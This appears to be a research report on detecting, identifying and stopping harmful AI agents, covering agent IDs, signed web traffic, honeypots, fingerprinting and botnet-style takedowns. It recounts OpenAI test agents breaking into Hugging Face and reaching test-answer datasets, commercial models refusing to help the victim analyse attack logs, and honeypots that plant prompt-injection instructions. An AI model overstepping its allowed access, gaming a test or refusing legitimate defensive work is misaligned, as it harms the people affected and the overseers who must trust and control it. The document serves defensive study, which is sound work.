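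In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user has an agent make scam phone calls through several sub-agents, which run at different companies. Each sub-agent shows its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that the police could probably do this by tracing internet addresses, though it might take longer. They also accept that a user running the agents privately can leave the IDs out, unless the telephone company refuses to connect an agent without one.

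An agent's ID can be linked to its user without showing everyone the user's name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this link to a car's number plate. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only to someone with a legal right to it, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

### How a website checks one

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design, which extends the system that lets people log in to one website with an account from another.

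Suppose a woman wants an agent to buy her a flight. She logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token (a small signed file) as proof of her identity. She then registers the agent, which gets its own token with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its model and limitations. She then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and limits what the agent may do and until when. For example, it might allow the agent to spend up to $400 with one airline this week.

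The airline's website checks with the provider that both identities are genuine and that she signed the delegation. It also checks that the delegation covers the purchase and is still valid. She can revoke the delegation before it expires, and any site that checks for revocations will then turn the agent away.

Agents often use their user's login, so a website can't tell which of the two is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that agents instead use tokens that name both the user and the agent, which would leave a clear record of which agent acted and for whom.

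None of these checks reveals what the user intends to do. A fraudster could complete every step truthfully and then commit fraud, although the police would know whom to look for. That should deter some people, especially in places where the police would act on the information.

An agent's ID can also cover the software it runs on. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) had each organisation record the approved model, tools and written instructions for its agents, so that another organisation could compare an agent's current set-up with that record. In their simulation, every attempt to swap in a different model succeeded without these checks and failed with them. The checks would help against an intruder like the one who replaced the DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect, but not against an operator who wants a model without safeguards, because the operator's own organisation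 writes the record and can approve any model.

### Signed web traffic in 2026

The web is adopting a simpler system called Web Bot Auth. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a way for a website to establish which service sent a request without taking the sender's word for it. The current draft standard is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by employees of Google and Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites for their owners.

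The company behind an agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and attaches the signature, the address of the public key and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, whoever signed the request had the private key that matches the public key at that address.

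But the website doesn't learn who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents whose operators want websites to recognise them. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can delete the key from the published list, but websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the list, which can last a day in the draft's example.

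A signature also usually identifies a company's service, not the customer using it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem with agents, since websites see only the intermediary. A website that blocks the intermediary because of one fraudster also blocks every honest customer. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a remedy, the Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's valid identity, so a website can't be sure that an AI model is involved.

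Few agents signed their requests at the start of the year. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only one, ChatGPT Agent, did. Seven published a stable name and a list of internet addresses that websites could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

Google has since started using the protocol for some of its agents, according to a May 2026 entry in its *Changelog*. Search Engine Land reports that Google wasn't yet signing every request from those agents and advised websites to keep using their older checks as well.

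Agents have little incentive to identify themselves to websites, because some sites refuse those that do. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites with an ordinary browser and with an otherwise identical one that identified itself as ChatGPT's agent. The self-declared agent got the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Only 5.7% of sites refused the browser when it used the name of an unknown bot.

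Honest agents do much better when they can prove who they are. Anthropic's real page-fetching agent, which uses addresses the company publishes, received 77% of the pages that websites had refused to give the researchers' imitation of it. Those websites were presumably checking the address, since the test didn't involve signatures. But a harmful operator will readily have its agent pretend to be a browser, and then the agent doesn't need to prove anything.

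### What a missing ID reveals

Suppose that a share $m$ of the agents visiting a website is harmful, and that none of these carries an ID. A share $a$ of the honest agents does. The chance that an agent without an ID is harmful is then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no ID}) = \frac{m}{m + (1-m)(1-a)}$$

The fraction is the number of harmful agents divided by the number of harmful agents plus honest agents without IDs. In the table, 1% of agents are assumed to be harmful.

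| Honest agents with an ID | Chance that an agent without one is harmful | Honest agents refused for each harmful one, if the site refuses all agents without IDs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 89 |
| 90% | 9% | 10 |
| 99% | 50% | 1 |

When 10% of honest agents have IDs, a missing ID barely raises the chance that an agent is harmful above the original 1%. The website gets most of the benefit as adoption rises from 90% to 99%. The last honest agents to get IDs would probably include many that people run privately on open-weight models, as careful harmful operators also do.

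Meunier and Major write that a website that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". This is nearly correct at present. Suppose 1% of agents were harmful and none of those had an ID that websites could check. If 7 in 30 honest agents had one, an agent without an ID would have a 1.3% chance of being harmful. A missing ID would be more informative if almost every honest agent had one, but how much more would depend on how common harmful agents are, which nobody has measured. If 99% of honest agents had an ID and only 1 agent in 1,000 were harmful, the chance would be 9%.

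A website can let agents without IDs use its service but limit how fast they act, as Chan and colleagues suggest in *IDs for AI Systems*. This is a sensible response to a 9% chance of harm. The limit may not affect an honest agent making one booking, but it will slow down an agent testing 50,000 stolen card numbers.

### Stolen and borrowed IDs

Some harmful agents will have IDs. If a share $s$ of them does, the chance becomes

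$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no ID}) = \frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s) + (1-m)(1-a)}$$

Suppose 1% of agents are harmful and 99% of honest agents carry IDs. If no harmful agents have IDs, an agent without one has about a 50% chance of being harmful. If half of the harmful agents have valid IDs, that chance falls to 34%, so a missing ID is still a strong warning. But a website that trusts IDs will probably admit the harmful agents that have them, which make up only about one in 200 of all agents with IDs. If harmful agents were as likely as honest ones to have an ID, IDs wouldn't help the website distinguish between them.

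The two shares are also likely to rise together. The more websites ask for an ID, the more reason criminals have to steal one. They already use other people's credentials, such as the stolen keys and accounts that several hackers used to reach Claude.

An operator can also pay someone else to register the agent. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an ID, because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. That risk should deter a business that relies on its ID every day, but not someone who needs $100 and has no other use for an ID.

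Agents make the theft of a key harder to notice because agents are easy to copy. A thousand agents can use a stolen copy of a key while the owner's agent carries on as usual. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, say that nobody can guarantee an agent is unique without tying its identity to particular hardware. They also cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. An organisation that shares one key among 40 agents would have trouble working out which requests came from a thief, and would have to cut off all 40 agents to stop the thief from using the key.

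### Agents that pass as people

The formula works only if a website can distinguish agents from humans. Often it can't, and human visitors have no agent ID to show. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that slightly more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. Suppose a website has 5,000 human visitors and 5,000 agents, and 50 of the agents are harmful. Even if 99% of the honest agents carry IDs, the visitors without one are 5,000 people, 50 harmful agents and about 50 honest agents, so the chance that any given one is a harmful agent is back down to about 1%.

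Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out traffic lights, to separate people from software. These have become unreliable as software has improved. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed an alternative called personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have it without revealing who they are. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there, so it can detect a person trying to open a second account but can't track them across other sites.

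These credentials would complement agent IDs by making honest people recognisable as well as honest agents. If 99% of the 5,000 people in the example had one, only 50 people would be left among the unidentified visitors, and the chance that such a visitor was a harmful agent would rise to one in three. South and colleagues would also let agents into spaces reserved for people if each agent could prove a link to a verified person.

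A harmful operator who is a real person can get a personhood credential honestly and let an agent use it. The credential would still limit the operator to one account per website. That would seriously hinder someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts to spread a rumour, but hardly affect someone who needs only one account to break into a company.

Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, reports that Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft are developing a related protocol, PACT, to verify legitimate web traffic without tracking users. Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, lists the online-shop company Shopify among its supporters.

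### China's divided register

Honest people may avoid agent IDs because they don't want every website to know who they are. A national system in China is meant to make agents traceable without telling websites whose they are. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described the system before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026.

A user first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. They then register the agent's public key with a second service, whose majority owner is the State Information Center, another government body. The ministry has no record of the agent, and the second service receives a code for the user instead of their name. Shops, platforms and other agents have neither record. To find out who is behind an agent, an authority has to use a legal process to compel both bodies to hand over their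 records.

If a website requires accountability, it checks a signed proof each time an agent makes a request. Once the system revokes an agent's credential, the agent fails the next check. This is much faster than waiting for websites to refresh their copies of a key. Other websites can still accept agents without any proof.

He and colleagues, some of whom work for the bodies that run the system, acknowledge its main weakness. Two organisations keep the two halves apart, but no encryption prevents the state from combining them, so a government that can compel both organisations can identify anyone's agent. He and colleagues argue that a request to two agencies at least leaves a record, but they don't judge whether Chinese law would prevent abuse. The design protects users well against a nosy online shop but much less well against the government, and the users with most to fear from the government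 may be dissidents, not criminals.

A harmful operator still has no reason to register an agent under their own name. The system could help indirectly by making registration more acceptable to everyone else, which would make a missing ID more informative. He and his colleagues also recognise that criminals may use a straw principal, a real person who registers an agent for somebody else. Tracing the agent would then lead to the wrong person, though that person might be able to name the operator.

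### How many agents are there?

Before a court can hold anyone responsible, it has to decide which agent caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a man asks Claude to speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult a service built on another company's model and send out a group of small open-weight agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection, and it is unclear whether the man was dealing with one AI agent or dozens.

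Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which links each action to a human, from thick identity, which identifies an agent that lasts over time and has consistent goals of its own. They think the law will need both, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. The threat of a penalty might stop an agent from breaking the law to achieve its goals, but only if the penalty falls on that agent.

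One proposal is a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be taken to court. Every official action would need the company's digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the human owners. The agents in charge would also have reason to share control only with agents that shared their goals, since any others might waste the company's money and computing power. Over time, each A-corp should therefore behave like a single agent with money and computing power to lose.

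For most harmful operators, thin identity would be enough. Someone who sends an agent to steal data is responsible for the theft, and a court doesn't need to know whether one agent or several carried it out. Thick identity might matter more for an agent that keeps running after its operator has died or gone to prison, because punishing the operator won't stop it. But an A-corp only deters an agent that is trying to save its resources for later. An agent told to do as much damage as possible might use them all in one attack.

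Such an operator also wouldn't set up an A-corp unless the agent needed one to operate. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they consider legal mandates. A law could forbid companies to rent computing power to agents outside the system, but an agent on its operator's own machine wouldn't need to rent any.

### Who would pay for the system?

Even if an agent's ID doesn't contain a name, the times and places at which it was used could be enough to work out who owns the agent. Hackers could also steal the database that links IDs to customers. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people's safety. They conclude that not every use of an agent should require a link to a person.

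An ID requirement could shut out people who run their own agents. A company such as OpenAI can issue IDs to millions of customers automatically, but someone running an open-weight model at home has no company to do this for them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated the certificates that websites use to prove their addresses. This would help hobbyists and small developers a great deal, but it would also help harmful operators, because a service that issues IDs automatically to anyone who asks can't do much checking. A stricter issuer would exclude more criminals, but also more honest people who lack the right documents or the patience.

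If issuers are careless, agents with a credential can even be less trustworthy than those without one. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from a seal. Fraudsters would have the same reason to seek out the least careful issuer of agent IDs.

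The companies that decide which IDs to accept would gain a lot of power. Weiss and colleagues say that more than 20% of the web, and 36% of the most-visited websites, rely on Cloudflare. Cloudflare manually approves the services on its list of "Verified" bots, according to its *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. A small developer that doesn't get on the list may have trouble reaching much of the web. Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries were responsible for most refusals of AI agents, and that 88% of the refusals of user-directed agents didn't appear in the public file where websites state their rules for bots. Cloudflare also sells tools for controlling this traffic, so it benefits if websites come to see unidentified agents as a threat.

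### Where a requirement could work

Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend trying IDs first where agents could do the most harm, such as by making large payments or contacting people. Payment and telephone companies already have customer accounts and can refuse to act for an agent that doesn't identify itself. A telephone company could require an ID before an agent made more than a few calls a day, and a payment company could require one for any transfer above $1,000. They could do this without waiting for 99% of the world's honest agents to get IDs, because they only need their own customers' agents to have them.

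Requiring agents to identify themselves would affect fraud more than hacking. A fraudster's agent has to ask a bank to move money or a telephone company to place a call, and either can refuse. An agent that breaks into a badly protected server doesn't ask the server's owner for anything. A company that leaves the default password on a database, as one of BOSSAI's victims did, is unlikely to have set it up to check agent IDs.

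## How can harmful agents be detected and shut down from outside?

An agent that breaks into a server leaves traces, even though it doesn't identify itself. The server records logins and commands, the network records where the traffic came from, and victims can compare their records. Defenders don't need access to the model to use these traces, so this approach can work even when the operator runs private weights. But they have to recognise the traces in time and then find something they can shut down.

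### What a target can see

Security software traditionally looks for things that appeared in earlier attacks, such as a particular malicious file or internet address. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to make such clues go out of date quickly. In 2025 Google found malware that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. GTG-20006's agents also reworked their malware until security products stopped detecting it.

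An agent's behaviour may be harder to disguise than its files.

| Trace | What may give an agent away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It reads and answers a page of text within two seconds | Ordinary attack software is just as fast |
| Traffic | It tries many routes in quick succession, day and night | Honest agents and security scanners do this too |
| Mistakes | It acts on flaws that don't exist, or explains itself at length in its code | Better models make fewer mistakes |
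| Infrastructure | The same server, account or password turns up at several victims | The operator can rent new servers |
| Response to a decoy | It follows written instructions that ordinary software ignores | Newer models are more suspicious |

Agents' mistakes can also mislead investigators. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, warns that agents leave behind evidence they have partly invented. The Bitcoin address in the JADEPUFFER ransom note may be an example. If so, anyone who tried to trace the attacker through it would have wasted their time.

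A target can lock an intruder out without knowing whether it is an AI agent. Knowing is still useful, because an agent will use a password as soon as it finds it, even on a weekend. If the agent runs on a closed model, the model's provider also has a record of its requests.

Even weak detection helps against a long attack. If defenders have a chance $p$ of noticing each step, an agent completes $n$ steps unnoticed with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 32-step attack like the one AISI simulates, that probability is 19% if $p$ is 5%, and 3% if $p$ is 10%. The true chance of escaping notice is probably higher, because a method that goes unnoticed once will often go unnoticed again.

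Someone also has to act on the alert. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never reviewed 67% of them.

### Palisade's honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any visit to it is suspicious. Defenders have used them since at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll left bait to track a West German hacker who was breaking into a California laboratory's computers. Most visitors today are simple programs that try common passwords on every machine they can find. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to find the AI agents among the visitors.

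Researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, modified Cowrie, a free program that imitates a server with remote login, to make it look vulnerable. They put copies at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave some of them names that suggested a government or defence site, and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

They then hid instructions for language models in the text that the server displays, using prompt injection as a defense. One message told the visitor to enter a secret command followed by the name of the first US president. A simple attack program ignores this because it can't interpret English, but a language model may obey. If the visitor obeyed, the server prompted it to write a poem about its original purpose for visiting, which could reveal the operator's instructions.

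A curious person might also follow the instructions, so Reworr and Volkov measured how fast the visitor replied. In their own tests, agents built on GPT-4o typically took 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. They counted a visitor as a confirmed agent only if it followed the instructions and replied quickly. One visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so they think it was probably a human.

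Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attempts to interact with it in about three months, of which eight might have come from AI agents. By December 2025, its public dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts, with 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 possible agents came from only seven internet addresses, so they may represent even fewer operators.

*Hunting for AI hackers*, an early post about the project, reasonably took such numbers at the time to mean that agents were at a very early stage of adoption for mass hacking. But according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the total had passed 21 million attempts by early 2026, while the agent counts were still 14 and three. The project had detected no new agents in more than four million further attempts, at a time when hackers were using agents elsewhere.

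One possible reason is that operators who use agents choose their targets and don't waste expensive models on random servers. Another is that developers have trained newer models to ignore planted instructions, so agents may be visiting the honeypot without following them. The data don't show which explanation is right, so three is a minimum. Ten addresses are also a tiny sample of the internet. Amazon runs a honeypot network with tens of thousands of sensors, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that existing networks like this one start looking for agents.

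A company can also set a much simpler trap by leaving a fake password inside its own network and watching for anyone who uses it. Even a suspicious agent can't tell whether the password is real without trying it. In one experiment, all 120 professional security testers spent time on decoys, including those told to expect some. Nobody has published a comparable test on agents in real attacks, but the trap doesn't rely on a weakness that only some models have.

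### Working out which model is attacking

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach from the Palisade honeypot, using decoys that ask an agent for information in exchange for something it wants. One decoy imitates a tool server that holds passwords for a group of substations. Before the server hands them over, the agent has to state which model it runs on, explain each request in writing, and wait for a delayed answer.

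Many agents simply name their model. If an agent doesn't give a usable name, the researchers compare its writing with samples from known models:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \cos(f - \mu,\; T_m - \mu)$$

Here $f$ records how often short sequences of text occur in the agent's writing, $T_m$ does the same for samples from model $m$, and $\mu$ is a central reference point. The formula picks the model whose writing is most similar to the agent's. Other parts of the decoy identify the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. For example, harnesses differ in how long they wait for a reply before giving up.

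Researchers using two decoys correctly identified an agent's model from among 15 options 90% to 92% of the time. They correctly identified its harness from among four options 92% of the time. When they told six of the models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped identify them.

These were the researchers' own agents, so nobody knows how well the method works on agents run by criminals. The formula always picks a model from its list, so it would misidentify one that only the operator has. A copy of a listed model with its refusals removed might still write enough like the original for the formula to identify it.

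Knowing which model an agent runs on helps the victim work out whom to contact. If the agent runs on Claude, Anthropic can look for the agent's requests and close the operator's account, but nobody can do this for a private copy of GLM-5.3.

Agents can spot decoys when told what to look for. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that recognised freely available honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt described the clues, and 19% of the time when it didn't. Defenders will probably need decoys that look more like their real systems, and such decoys cost more to build and maintain.

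Other researchers try to trap or disrupt the agent once it is inside. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes decoys that lure attacking agents into an isolated copy of a system. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) exploit the weaknesses of language models to defend against agents that run on them.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose decoys for detecting an agent that has escaped its operator's control. Such an agent would need computing power and money, so defenders could plant fake chip clusters and cryptocurrency wallets and watch for agents that try to access them. They admit that this is speculative, and distinguishing an escaped agent from one that still obeys its operator is an unsolved problem.

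### A weekend at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a hacking test. OpenAI hadn't wanted this, but Hugging Face's staff didn't know that. The agents worked through the weekend with no human directing them, much as a harmful operator's agents might.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the whole episode at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Saturday 11 July alone accounted for 7,677 of them. Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them while the attack was under way. The agents also passed their commands and results through ordinary public websites, which a filter for disreputable addresses would let through.

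Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with noticing the intrusion. The company uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts eventually revealed the break-in. But by the time staff cut off the intruder's network access on Monday, the intruder had spent the weekend moving between internal systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

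The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models. The agents had mainly been looking for answers to the test, and they reached five datasets that contained solutions.

The staff used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the passwords that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from activity meant to distract. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. noze adds that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in them because the intruder had encoded its traffic, and that decoding it uncovered the rest.

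OpenAI had a much better view because it ran the agents and owned the machines, but it still missed several chances to stop them. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network, and the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken over an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and made some repairs. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

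OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. It had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but as a customer worried about its own data. Reused infrastructure revealed the link. In files that its agents had stored in an outside account, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across that account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

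Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the missed warnings as a question about AI companies' internal safeguards, but they also matter for attacks by harmful operators. If a company with full access to its agents' logs can take weeks to respond to warning signs, a victim who sees only one end of the attack may take longer. A harmful operator also won't contact the victim to share information.

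### When the model refuses the victim

Hugging Face's staff first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the logs. The logs contained large amounts of real attack code, and according to noze, Claude Opus and Fable treated analysing an exploit as if it were launching one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines.

Hugging Face hasn't said how much time it lost to the refusals, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job. But the company has specialist staff and suitable hardware. A hospital with two IT workers would have struggled to set up a large open-weight model during a break-in.

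The attacking agents didn't face the same obstacle, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for its test. A harmful operator could download a model that doesn't refuse. Against such an operator, strict refusals by a commercial model may hinder only the victim.

Hugging Face reasonably says this isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. If a model helped anyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in, the amateur who posed as a security tester could have made that claim too. Anthropic and OpenAI instead approve defenders in advance.

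SANS advises companies to test an open-weight model in advance rather than rely on such approval, because "an exception process is not a fallback". This is good advice for large companies, but smaller ones would need someone else, such as a national security agency or an incident-response firm, to keep a tested model ready for them.

### What a model provider sees

The provider of a closed model can often see an attack before the target does. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies the users' actions using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and records 13,873 instances of 482 techniques.

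Most of this activity was preparation for attacks. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and about 65% used it to make files harder to detect or analyse. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. A company under attack sees little of the preparation, so defenders lose most of their early warning when an operator switches to a private model.

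Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic designed the score and chose accounts it knew a lot about, and it accepts that better detection may explain part of the rise.

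The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002, a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025, got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, while some low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of set-up.

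Even the provider of a closed model may see only part of an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a study in which researchers split the writing of malicious code between Claude 3 Opus and Llama 70B, an open-weight model. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. Anthropic would have seen only the requests to Claude, which might have looked harmless, and if Llama had been running privately, no outsider would have seen the rest. When every step runs on privately hosted models, no provider sees any of the attack.

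### Who tells whom

Companies and governments already warn each other through several channels. Anthropic says it regularly shares technical clues, hackers' methods and the results of its investigations with partners in industry and government. Many industries have centres where members exchange warnings about attacks. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats. Software makers also take reports of flaws through established channels, and OpenAI used one in July to tell JFrog about the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's software.

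Sharing information about attacks would help even against an operator whom no provider can see. Suppose an agent attacks 50 organisations and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. If that organisation quickly passes on the agent's address and methods, the other 49 can check for an attack that most of them might otherwise never notice.

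The existing channels are badly suited to this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that sharing centres usually serve one industry or country, while an agent can attack many at once. BOSSAI's targets included banks, universities and emergency services in 11 countries. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that chooses and links the stages of an attack, so one company can't easily describe this behaviour to another. Companies can also be sued for sharing threat information. A 2015 US law protects them from some of these lawsuits, but it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it.

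It is also unclear how much information gets through. Anthropic doesn't publish a full list of what it passes on or to whom. Its public reports can appear months after the events they describe, too late to protect anyone from those attacks. California and the European Union require some developers to report serious incidents, but developers can't report misuse of copies of their models that they can't monitor.

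Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for alerts about agents and an international exchange to collect these alerts from model providers, cloud companies and others. They model the exchange, which has not been built, on the Global Signal Exchange, which shares signs of online fraud. It would have to check the alerts it receives, because attackers can plant false clues. In one case, attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those companies.

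### Switching an agent off

The provider of a closed model can stop an agent by closing the operator's account, at least until the operator finds another. For an agent on a rented server, the victim has to persuade the hosting company to shut it down, or the police have to seize the machine. A hosting company can act within hours if its terms allow it. Police usually need a court order, and help from another country if the server is abroad.

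They also need to identify the right server. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly through an application that belonged to another company's customer. The address in a victim's logs may therefore belong to a second victim, and shutting down the server at that address would hurt the second victim while the agent looked for another route.

No one seems to have published a case in which police shut down a harmful agent running on private weights. The closest comparison is botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely.

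| Botnet | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rustock, 2011 | Microsoft got a court order and seized its control servers | It never recovered |
| Mirai, 2016–17 | Its creators pleaded guilty in the United States | They had already published the code, and others built new versions |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police in several countries took over its servers and removed it from victims' computers | It was back after ten months |
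| Qakbot, 2023 | The FBI took control and removed it from infected computers | Its malware reappeared within four months |

As with Mirai's code, arresting someone doesn't remove the copies of a model that other people hold. Agents may also recover faster than Emotet or Qakbot did. A botnet's owner has to infect thousands of computers again, but an agent's operator needs only a backup of the model and somewhere to run it. Copying 750 gigabytes to a new server takes less than two hours on a connection of one gigabit per second.

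Seizing a server can still be worthwhile. An operator who runs a large model at home would have to replace expensive hardware. Files on the server may also identify the operator and the victims, as they did when researchers found BOSSAI's server.

Some researchers have tried attacking the agent in return. Pasquini and colleagues describe a system whose planted instructions lead an agent to compromise its own operator's machine. They don't consider this generally usable, since it amounts to hacking back. Many countries forbid that, and it could damage an innocent person's computer.

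An arrest is more likely to have a lasting effect, especially if the operator works alone. If the suspects detained in Taiwan did run BOSSAI, their detention would be a rare example of police stopping an operator who used private models. But police can't easily arrest someone whose government protects them. The United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running a large botnet and later offered $3 million for help in catching him, yet he remained free in Russia for years.

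If the agent no longer needs instructions, the police also have to find its server, and the operator's payment records may be the quickest way to do that.

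## How much protection comes from making targets harder to attack?

Even if nobody can stop harmful agents from existing, governments and companies can make it harder for these agents to exploit computers, bank accounts and people.

### Adapting to harmful agents

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues expect that controlling which models people build and share will get harder, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. To control every such model, a government would have to supervise smaller and smaller organisations, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

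Bernardi and colleagues also recommend adaptation, which means accepting that AI will spread and reducing the harm that follows. In their main example, a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them (remedy). These steps all work whatever model the criminal uses.

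In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action about AI-assisted attacks. Uren thinks the agencies have given up on keeping strong hacking abilities from malicious people, and expects tightening security across government and industry to be "a heavy lift".

### Project Glasswing

Defenders can do some of that work before open-weight models catch up, which takes four to seven months by AISI's measurements. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that make or run important software, so that they could fix the software's flaws first.

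Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many flaws Anthropic had reported to these projects by May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

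| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the project's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

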